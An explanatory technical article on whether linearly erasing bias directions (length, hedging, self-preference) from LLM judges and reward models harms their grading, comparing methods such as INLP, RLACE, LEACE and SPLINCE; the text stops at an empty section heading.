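# Does erasing a bias direction damage a model's judgment?

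## Bias directions, erasure and AI evaluators

Developers of language models use other models for much of the grading of answers. These evaluators score test answers, choose between candidate replies and supply the reward signal for training. Their grades are also affected by things unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length, its supposed author or how sure it sounds. One proposed remedy, called erasure, is to find the pattern in the evaluator's internal numbers that represents the unwanted cue, known as a bias direction, and delete it while leaving the rest of the model alone.

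A grader comparing two correct answers to a school maths problem, one about 170 words long and the other about 480, may give the longer one the higher score. An engineer might propose fixing this by deleting the grader's "length direction". *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of bias using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each test included a concise correct answer, a padded version of it, and an incorrect answer about as long as the concise one. An older reward model (a model that gives each answer a single numerical score) did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but it chose the padded correct answer over the same incorrect one at a high rate. Its choices depended mainly on padding and hardly at all on whether the arithmetic was right. Deleting the length direction would target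 a real fault, but it would also remove whatever else the grader stores along that direction.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using the preceding text. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. In a model with eight billion parameters, an activation typically holds about four thousand numbers. Studies of evaluators usually read the activation at the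 last token, by which point the model has processed the whole question and answer.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with four thousand axes, and a direction as an arrow in that space. Both are lists of numbers, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the point lies along the arrow. If the activations for long answers lie far along an arrow and those for short answers lie near its start, the arrow is a candidate length direction. The arrow can mix all the entries, so no single entry has to represent length.

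The simplest way to find such an arrow is the difference of means. The engineer collects texts with the cue and matching texts without it, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the cue) − (mean activation without the cue)

Fein and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for concise correct answers from the mean for padded correct answers to the same questions, then rescaled the difference to length one to get the bias direction. This subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, including any the engineer didn't intend to capture. If an activation had only two entries, and the averages were (1, 4) for concise answers and (4, 4) for padded ones, the difference would be (3, 0), so length would lie along the first axis. If the padded answers were also clearer, and clarity raised their second entry to 5, the difference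 would be (3, 1), and erasing that direction would also remove some information about clarity.

Another way to find a bias direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from activations whether a text has the cue. A linear probe multiplies the activation by learned weights and sums the result, so its weights also form a direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016. But training picks the weights that best separate the two classes, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, and these need not point the way activations move when the cue changes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore favour the difference of means for changing what a model depends on, provided other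 factors are controlled. It also worked better than the probes they tried on an image classifier.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of estimation method matters for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to give a grade. The study estimated bias directions with six methods. Three summarised how activations shifted when the cue appeared, and three drew a boundary between biased and unbiased inputs. Within each group, the directions nearly coincided (cosines of at least 0.91). Between the groups, the cosines were 0.55 to 0.65, or angles of 50 to 57 degrees. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the two groups clearly capture something in common. Still, erasing a direction from one group leaves roughly 80% of the length of a direction from the other.

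A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses what the probe detects. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed in a simulation that a linear probe can recover the underlying variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network is about a hundred units wide. Their pretrained models were vision models, but the argument about rich feature maps does not depend on images. A cue that a probe can read may make up only a small part of the activation, and the evaluator may not use it at all. Fel and colleagues distinguish encoding a concept from relying on it. A reward model can acceptably encode that a reply agrees with the user, but it should not prefer the reply for that reason. Erasure is meant to end the reliance by removing the encoding, which is more than the engineer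 strictly needs.

### Judges, reward models and their biases

An LLM judge reads a question and an answer in a grading prompt and outputs a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and names the better one, often with a short explanation. A reward model has a similar internal structure, but its developers have replaced the text output with a single number and trained it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. It usually reads one answer at a time. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The readout is the part of a judge or reward model that turns the edited activation into a score. For a reward model edited at its last layer, the readout can be a single weighted sum.

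Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call an evaluator biased if its verdict shifts systematically when an irrelevant attribute or the surrounding context changes but the quality of the answers does not. They distinguish bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 either lacks the knowledge or did not apply it carefully, and erasing a cue will not fix either problem.

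Length bias is among the oldest known biases, and it now runs in both directions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding, while all five 2026 judges they tested turn against the better answer when it is padded. Fein and colleagues saw the same reversal between older and newer reward models. Judges also lean on raw length when rating verbosity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

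Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, has nearly disappeared from current LLM judges. In a test by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping two answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same comparison did for the two 2024 judges, and at most 6 more for the 2026 judges. The order of answers can't affect a reward model that scores them one by one, but the model can still favour an option for its place in a list inside the text. Fein and colleagues measured this effect in all five reward models they tested.

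The evidence on self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output, is more contested. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a fixed pool and then grade each other's choices, so writing style could not reveal which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. This preference disappeared when the analysis adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the graders, and excluded two graders that hardly distinguished good from bad. But labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it. Before trying to erase "self-preference", an engineer should probably check whether the judge is responding to style or to a label.

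Stated authority covers famous names and citations attached to an answer. These can make a model less likely to choose the answer, rather than more. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Adding a fake citation to the better answer cut the median model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. The 2026 LLM judges also tended to mark down answers with such citations. Some of the invented references were implausible, so this response may be partly justified.

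Confidence and agreement with the user matter most for reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also tested questions that each of the five models otherwise got right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Four parts of judgment quality

A grader's accuracy involves four properties, and an edit can damage any one of them without damaging the others.

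Agreement with gold labels is how well an evaluator's individual verdicts match trusted verdicts obtained independently of it. The simplest measure is the share that match. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, 80% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.6.

Ranking means putting a whole set of answers in order. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out that a system can reproduce the spread of human marks and still put the answers in the wrong order. Which part of the order matters depends on the use. If an evaluator ranks 64 candidates perfectly and an edit then swaps the top two, the rank correlation with the true order drops only to 0.99995, but best-of-64 now returns the second-best answer.

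Calibration is about the size of scores. A verdict given with 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten, and a large gap between two scores should reflect a large gap in quality. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs. Both ranked the methods in the same order, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large. The sample is too small to settle which was right, but it does show that rank correlation would have hidden the disagreement. Calibration can also improve while rank correlation stays the same. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tried 17 ways of recalibrating judge scores, and 14 significantly improved on the raw scores, while the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494.

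General ability on hard tasks is easy to overlook because many test comparisons do not require it. Lukassen and colleagues cite a comparison in which the typed decision model Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be determined directly from the text, but fell behind on maths and code. Similarly, easy pairs would not reveal an edit that weakened only a model's ability to check calculations.

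None of the four directly measures bias. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models with almost identical accuracy on unaltered answers, 83.1% and 83.0%. Adding irrelevant cues overturned 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

### Erasing, steering, retraining and rescoring

Erasure gives every activation the same value along the bias direction, usually by projecting the direction out, so that long and short answers no longer differ along it. The readout normally stays frozen. The cue is linearly guarded if no linear predictor can then guess it from the activations better than a constant guess would. *LEACE* (2023) describes the ideal as removing the target concept while keeping everything else fixed.

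Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations or subtracts it, so long and short answers shift equally and the distance between them stays the same. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation, then subtracting αv from every h lowers every score by α(w·v) and leaves the ranking unchanged. Steering can reorder answers only if the later layers respond nonlinearly or if only some answers are steered. Xu and colleagues steered LLM judges at intermediate and late layers, subtracting the bias vector only from inputs whose scores the cue was already known to have lowered. Scores returned close to their original level. Adding the vector to clean inputs reproduced the bias, and random vectors of equal length had less than about a tenth of the effect. They present this as a test of causation, not as a debiasing method.

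Other remedies do not edit directions. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress individual neurons whose activity tracks a bias, fewer than 2% of the total. Retraining changes the evaluator's weights. Zhou and colleagues train on pairs in which the worse answer contains the cue the evaluator tends to favour, and Fel and colleagues penalise the readout for depending on a concept, though the model may still encode it. Rescoring corrects the evaluator's output, as in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates verdicts within many groups of answers at once, such as those from the judge's own model family.

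All of these share a target, which Fein and colleagues state carefully for length. They do not ask that scores be unrelated to length overall, only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed. The distinction matters because cues often carry some information about quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites length corrections that lowered overall preference accuracy. Write s(q, z) for the score of an answer with quality q and cue z, and s′ for the score after the edit. The edit should satisfy two conditions:

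- s′(q, z₁) = s′(q, z₂): at fixed quality, changing the cue does not change the score.
- s′(q₂, z) − s′(q₁, z) = s(q₂, z) − s(q₁, z): at a fixed cue, a difference in quality counts for as much as before.

A grader that gives every answer a 5 meets the first condition perfectly, so a fall in measured bias is no evidence about whether the second is met. Both conditions can hold exactly only if quality and the cue contributed separately and additively to the original score. If they did not, the edited grader should still separate good answers from bad at least as well as before. In the engineer's case, the padded and concise correct answers should receive the same score, and both should still score higher than the incorrect one.

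## How linear erasure works and how little it can change

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) traces linear erasure to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 used the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction in word embeddings (fixed vectors for single words), then removed it. Later methods differ in how they find the direction, how many directions they remove and what they do to the rest of the vector. Most tests concern gender, but the same mathematics applies to answer length in a reward model.

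### Projecting out a single direction

Let h be an activation and p a bias direction of length one, so that p·h is how far h lies along p. Orthogonal projection subtracts that much of p:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The engineer needs to fit only p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). After the edit, p·h′ is zero for every text, and the part of h perpendicular to p is unchanged. This doesn't guarantee that the edit removes all information about length, because a new probe may still read length from other directions if p was poorly estimated.

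A partial version, h′ = h − α(p·h)p with α between 0 and 1, removes only some of the component. If p is the difference of means, the gap between the average long answer and the average short one is multiplied by 1 − α. The average length bonus from a frozen linear readout shrinks in the same proportion, so a tenth of it remains when α = 0.9. But the partial edit destroys no information, because dividing the remaining component along p by 1 − α restores the original activation. A readout refitted without any penalty on large weights could therefore recover the whole bias. Ravfogel and colleagues note more generally that a linear edit has to delete at least one dimension to guard a concept.

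### Training classifiers to find the directions

Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that projecting out hand-picked directions left much of the gender information in place. *Null It Out* therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions. The engineer trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, then projects out its weight vector, which makes that classifier useless. The engineer then trains a new classifier on the projected activations, projects out its weight vector too, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common class.

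Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the successive directions are perpendicular and that the combined edit is an orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, n rounds remove at most n dimensions. Removing learned directions worked better than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier correctly guessed a word's gender association 54.4% of the time after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after ten hand-picked ones. The concept is guarded once new classifiers fail to predict it, but the method doesn't limit how many rounds this takes. The same experiments used 35 rounds for word embeddings and 300 for biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model.

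Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain part of this. INLP often uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary in the widest gap between the two classes. Only points near the gap affect its weights, so projecting along those weights can leave most of the two classes apart, and the next classifier can still separate them.

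*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a linear predictor to minimise the error in guessing the concept, and the other chooses a projection that removes k dimensions to maximise that error. For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove one direction, the covariance between activation and concept. The best linear predictor then does no better than a constant.

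They had no such formula for classification, where the search is hard because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. Their method, RLACE, avoids this problem by searching a larger set, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. It alternates between improving one player's choice and improving the other's. There is no proof that the result guards the concept exactly. On word embeddings, removing one direction lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from perfect to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20 directions.

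### Mean projection, SAL and the zero-covariance test

If the covariance gives the right direction to remove, the engineer can find it without a classifier. Haghighatkhah and colleagues project out the difference between the two class means, which they call mean projection. One such projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 projections. They worried that a few outliers could skew a mean, so they also proposed a version based on a kind of multidimensional median, which has a worst-case guarantee but takes a lot of computation.

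*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method that handles concepts with more than two values. SAL computes the covariance between each entry of the activation and each concept variable. A standard matrix decomposition then ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, and the engineer removes the top k. For a two-valued concept, SAL is the same operation as mean projection.

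Later papers clarified what these methods guarantee. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) extends guardedness to any type of predictor, requiring only that no predictor of that type beat a constant guess by some small ε or more. For linear predictors, *LEACE* shows that activations guard a concept if and only if every entry has zero covariance with it, so guardedness can be tested without a predictor.

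The argument is short. Let z be 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and let π be the share of long answers. Then

Cov(h, z) = π(1 − π) × (mean activation of long answers − mean activation of short answers)

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means coincide. It also points the same way as the difference-of-means bias direction.

If the means are equal, any linear predictor has the same average output for long and short answers. Under a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, varying predictions never do better in expectation than their average, so no linear predictor can beat a constant. If the means differ, start from the best constant prediction and shift the weights slightly along the difference. This raises the predictions for long answers relative to short ones and lowers the cross-entropy, so a linear predictor can beat the constant.

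The restriction to convex losses matters for graders because equal average scores do not ensure equal win rates. Suppose four long answers have edited scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four short ones have 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average zero, so the scores have no covariance with length. But a cutoff at zero still classifies six of the eight answers correctly by length, and a short answer picked at random beats a long one in 9 of the 16 possible pairings. The restriction also explains why Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who counted misclassifications, could worry about outliers, while *LEACE* could prove that mean projection always achieves linear guardedness.

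### LEACE and the meaning of "least change"

An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix P and adds a constant changes the covariance c = Cov(h, z) to Pc, so the edit guards the concept exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the matrix among these that minimizes the mean squared distance between h and h′.

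The general formula works in steps. It centres the activations and whitens them, which means rescaling them so that all directions have variance one and no two are correlated. It then finds the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening on that part and subtracts it from the original. For a single concept, with μ the mean activation and Σ the activations' covariance matrix, this comes to

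h′ = h − [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c] c

The numerator is the best linear estimate of the answer's length z from the activation h, minus the average length. So LEACE moves the activation along c in proportion to this difference.

Orthogonal projection moves activations along c too. In fact every projection that deletes only c has the form

h′ = h − [g·(h − μ)] c, with g·c = 1

apart from a constant shift. The vector g acts as a gauge that sets how far each activation moves. Orthogonal projection uses c itself as the gauge (suitably rescaled), and LEACE uses Σ⁻¹c. Because all the movement is along one line, a different yardstick for distance multiplies every candidate's total by the same factor, and the winner stays the same. This is the simplest case of a general result in *LEACE*: one edit is the smallest under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

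An example from the paper's appendix shows why LEACE changes the representation less than orthogonal projection does. In a two-entry vector, the first entry and the concept are each −1 or 1 at random, independently, and the second entry is their sum. Orthogonal projection has to set the second entry to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first entry, which contains no information about the concept, for a mean squared change of 1.

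"Least change" therefore refers to distance and doesn't account for answer quality. A small edit can harm an evaluator's judgment more than a large one if it changes something the readout uses. LEACE can also lengthen some activations, which orthogonal projection never does. In some models, this caused numerical instability when LEACE was applied at every layer, until the developers blended it with an orthogonal projection, which still prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

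LEACE also needs more data than mean projection, which requires only two averages. For activations with four thousand entries, Σ contains about eight million distinct numbers, and a few hundred answer pairs are too few to estimate them accurately. The developers used about four million tokens to fit LEACE for their language models.

### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with quality

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the missing information about the task. Their method is SPLINCE, spelled SPLICE in some versions. Let q be a quality label, such as correct or incorrect, and let t be Cov(h, q). SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints:

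- Pc = 0, so the concept is linearly guarded.
- Pt = t, so each entry of the activation keeps its covariance with quality.

Their general solution is P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW, where W is the whitening matrix and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span all directions perpendicular to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V span the whitened quality covariance and the directions perpendicular to both covariances.

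With one concept and one quality label, the gauge form gives the answer more directly. The mean squared change is proportional to gᵀΣg. LEACE minimises this subject to g·c = 1. The second constraint, Pt = t, adds the requirement g·t = 0, meaning that the gauge must not respond to the quality direction. The solution is to subtract from c the part it shares with t and then proceed as in LEACE:

g = Σ⁻¹r / (cᵀΣ⁻¹r), where r = c − [(cᵀΣ⁻¹t) / (tᵀΣ⁻¹t)] t

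The same algebra gives the additional change to the activations that SPLINCE's extra constraint requires. Let ρ be the correlation between the best linear guesses of length and quality from the activation. SPLINCE's mean squared change is LEACE's divided by 1 − ρ², so the two methods coincide when ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, SPLINCE's mean squared change is more than five times LEACE's, and at ρ = 1 no edit can satisfy both constraints. Holstege and colleagues list such distortion as a limitation and report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

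### An example with two entries

Suppose an activation has only two entries, h₁ and h₂. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The activation's covariance with length points along (1, 0). Its covariance with quality is (0.6, 0.8), and quality has variance 1. A frozen readout with weights (1, 1) adds the two entries to get the score.

Before any edit, the score's covariance with quality is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and its variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so its correlation with quality is 1.4/√3, or 0.81. All three edits must delete (1, 0), which leaves h₂ as the only source of information. Orthogonal projection replaces h₁ with zero. LEACE replaces it with 0.5h₂, the best guess of h₁ from h₂. SPLINCE replaces it with 0.75h₂, which restores the lost covariance because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

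| Edit | Edited activation | Score | Mean squared change | Covariance with quality | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, h₂) | h₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| LEACE | (0.5h₂, h₂) | 1.5h₂ | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| SPLINCE | (0.75h₂, h₂) | 1.75h₂ | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0.80 |

Orthogonal projection and SPLINCE both produce a score that is a positive multiple of h₂, so they put any set of answers in the same order and are identical when measured by correlation. Orthogonal projection looks destructive and SPLINCE looks harmless when measured by covariance, which also depends on the scale of the scores. Losing scale is different from losing the ability to rank answers. Scale matters if the engineer compares scores with a fixed threshold or adds them to another reward, but it doesn't affect a best-of-N choice.

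INLP would do much worse here. With least-squares regression as its classifier, the first weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.5) rather than (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves some covariance with length along the one remaining dimension, so a second round deletes that dimension too, and every answer gets the same score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove in the RLACE paper that the direction that best predicts a concept usually differs from the one whose removal best hides it.

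### Frozen and refitted readouts

In two dimensions the three edits had to agree on the ranking, since only one dimension was left. With thousands of dimensions they can disagree, but only under certain readouts. Theorem 2 of Holstege and colleagues concerns a linear readout refitted after erasure with no penalty on the size of its weights. If two projections delete the same subspace, the refitted readouts make identical predictions. (The theorem assumes that the training loss has a single best solution.)

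The proof uses the fact that both projections keep the same information. If one projection maps two texts' activations to the same point, those activations differ only within the deleted subspace, so the other projection also maps them to a single point. An invertible linear map therefore converts one set of edited activations into the other, and the refitted weights can absorb that map. SAL at full strength, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete the same subspace, so choosing among them makes no difference after such a refit.

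Even the best possible linear readout loses some accuracy after the edit. In the example, its correlation with quality was 0.83 before the edit, somewhat better than the frozen readout's, and is 0.80 afterwards. Explained variance falls from 0.69 to 0.64, or by 7.7%, which is exactly ρ². Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use a similar quantity, interference, which is the fraction by which one concept becomes harder to predict after LEACE removes another. They then transform the representation to separate the unwanted concept from the task before erasing. Across their datasets and baseline methods, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, with about as much of the concept still readable.

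The choice of projection matters in two cases. The first is when the readout is refit with a penalty on large weights. If an edit has shrunk a useful signal, the readout needs larger weights to use it, and the penalty discourages them. In Holstege and colleagues' tests, the differences between methods disappeared as the penalty weakened.

The other is a frozen readout, which is the usual situation for an LLM judge, since retraining everything after the edited layer is expensive. For frozen linear weights w, the edited score is

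w·h′ = w·h − (w·c)[g·(h − μ)]

The factor w·c is the covariance between the original score and length. These edits change the score only if that covariance is nonzero, and the correction grows with the size of the bias. The gauge determines which answers lose points, so two gauges can lead to different rankings of the same answers. Shao and colleagues had already warned that feeding projected vectors to an unchanged classifier can hurt its performance, with their method and with others.

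### What steering shares with erasure

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that a common form of activation steering is exactly the LEACE edit when the activations have mean zero and, after rescaling, variance one in every direction. This steering replaces h with h − (s·h)s, where s is the difference of means scaled to length one. The two edits match because Σ is then the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹c is just c and the LEACE gauge becomes the orthogonal one. Real activations rarely meet this condition, so the projection usually changes them more than it has to, though it still linearly erases the concept.

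Gaintseva and colleagues describe this operation as steering in erasure mode, but it removes a different amount from each text. Subtracting one fixed vector from every text leaves Cov(h, z) unchanged, so a linear readout can still predict z. Subtracting twice the projection, h − 2(s·h)s, reflects the activation and reverses the sign of the covariance. A frozen linear readout that favoured long answers would then favour short ones by the same average margin. At some layers, an engineer can build either the erasure or the reflection into the model's weights, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

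A fixed vector can erase a concept if texts receive it according to their label. *LEACE* derives the best edit for the case where the label is available for every text at the time of use:

h′ = h − (z − mean of z) × Cov(h, z)/Var(z)

For a two-valued cue such as long versus short answers, the version of LEACE that uses the label shifts the two groups by different amounts so that their means are equal. It changes the activations even less than ordinary LEACE does. For length, the label is always available from a token count. With a linear readout, the edited score equals the original score minus its regression line on length, so an engineer could get the same result by fitting that line to the scores, without editing the activations.

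### What linear erasure leaves behind

Zero covariance constrains only the group averages. Suppose that after erasure all short answers lie near 0 on some axis, while half the long ones lie at −2 and half at 2. The two groups have the same mean, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a readout that squares the value separates them perfectly.

In the word-embedding experiments, nonlinear traces of gender remained after erasure. After INLP, a linear classifier identified a word's gender association 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network did so 85.0% of the time. A nonlinear classifier was 81.6% accurate after mean projection, and two kinds of nonlinear classifier were each more than 90% accurate after RLACE.

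Some methods target these traces directly. Shao and colleagues extended SAL to nonlinear functions of the activation. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and moves each activation towards the probe's decision boundary, without reducing the number of dimensions. But *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted for one family of nonlinear functions generalise poorly to others. It conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor and leave the rest intact unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated.

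How much this matters depends on where the edit is made. Ravfogel and colleagues advise passing linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. A reward model edited just before a weighted sum meets this condition, but an LLM judge edited in a middle layer does not, because its later layers are nonlinear and may reconstruct the concept from the remaining information. *LEACE* handles deep networks by erasing at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations changed by the earlier edits.

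The guarantee also holds only on average over the texts used for fitting, and it carries over to new texts only if they resemble those. It may not hold within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which a linear classifier can't predict gender across all professions but still can among nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on one profession at a time. Similarly, a linear classifier may still be able to predict length among the correct answers even if it can't across all answers.

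## When the erased direction also carries information about quality

Linear erasure removes a cue's average effect across all the texts used to fit it. When the cue is length, that effect is pure bias if good and bad answers are equally likely to be long. But if good answers are more often long, part of the effect comes from quality, and erasure removes that part too. An engineer can estimate this damage before making the edit.

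### Irrelevant, correlated and contributing cues

An irrelevant cue, such as an answer's position in a shuffled list, is equally common among good and bad answers, and changing it doesn't change an answer's quality. A correlated cue is more common among good answers (or among bad ones), but adding it to an answer wouldn't change its quality. Holstege and colleagues give the example of hiring, where some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender markers from CVs may make it harder to predict a candidate's profession. A contributing cue is part of what makes an answer good, as when a longer answer includes a step the reader needs.

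An engineer can first compare the share of good answers with and without the cue. If the shares are about the same, the cue is irrelevant to quality. If they differ, the engineer can change only the cue in individual answers and get new gold labels. If the labels change, the cue contributes to quality. Otherwise, it is only correlated with quality.

The second check needs an experiment or trusted labels, because many reward functions fit the same preference data equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the question and the other tracked features are fixed. The classification therefore depends on which other features the engineer tracks. For example, length may look relevant if tone is the only other tracked feature, but turn out to be spurious once completeness is tracked too.

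### Length

Length can belong to any of the three groups, depending on what the extra text contains. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split a judge's preference into two components. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question).

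Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the baseline answers and to judge. Pasting an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below the 50% expected of an unchanged answer. Illogical or inconsistent answers with about the same information mass as the baseline also lost. When the prompt asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. So GPT-4 seems to have favoured long answers mainly because they usually contain more information. But the paper defines quality as whatever the annotator prefers, so the experiment explains GPT-4's preferences and can't show that they are right.

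An answer's informativeness can mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that grade answers about images. They were more than 65% accurate on data where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers rebalanced the data to raise that share to half, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. The judges had largely relied on informativeness, which correlated with the right choice in the original data, instead of checking the image.

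*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right length for an answer depends on the question. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with two that had been trained, using earlier methods, to ignore length. The ordinary model was 62.2% accurate, and the other two were 59.1% and 57.9% accurate. On pairs where the researchers considered length relevant, the ordinary model failed 19% of the time, and the other two failed 44% and 45% of the time. A fourth model, which learned from the prompt how much weight to give length, was 63.2% accurate.

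Part of the rise in failures comes from how Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs, which was by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. The loss of overall accuracy is better evidence, though the labels are human preferences and may include people's own bias towards length. These methods also retrain the reward model instead of erasing a direction. Still, the result suggests that removing length's influence on a grader's scores in every case can lower its accuracy.

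### Expressed confidence

Confident wording is a correlated cue if writers tend to sound sure when they are right. This link is weak in machine-written answers. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the phrases models use to express confidence don't reliably indicate whether short answers in English are correct.

Confidence can also make an answer better or worse, depending on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues give an ideal order, from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged incorrect and direct incorrect, with ties allowed between neighbours. Under this order, hedging must not raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one. A readout that gives hedging one fixed weight can meet both requirements only if that weight is zero. Erasing the hedging direction sets the weight to zero, so the grader can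 meet the ideal order, but only by tying hedged and direct answers that are equally correct. The grader stops penalising honest doubt but can no longer reward a writer for hedging at the right time.

### Self-preference

Authorship is a cue that correlates with quality. Changing the name on an answer doesn't change its quality, but a strong model's answers are right more often than a weak model's. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judge models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and code, where correctness can be checked. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

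On 500 maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Yet when only the other model was correct, Qwen chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time. Together, these figures imply that such cases were rare, about 4 in 100 of these pairs. Authorship and correctness almost coincide in such data, so erasing a direction fitted to authorship would remove much of the linear information about correctness.

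The 86% may also have little to do with a judge recognising its own writing. A judge that makes the same mistake when solving and when grading will also choose its own answer, and erasing the authorship direction wouldn't correct the mistake. Consistent with this, judges made fewer harmful choices when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

How a study measures self-preference determines which judge looks biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how medical judges rated their own answers with how outside judges rated them. Opus placed its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the outside judges also ranked it first, and it inflated its own scores by only 0.02. Qwen 3.5 122B won 30.2% of its comparisons, yet inflated its own scores more than any other judge except Gemini Flash. An engineer who relied on win rates would try to correct Opus. But outside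 judges can share a bias, so their ratings are weaker evidence than gold labels.

### What global erasure deletes

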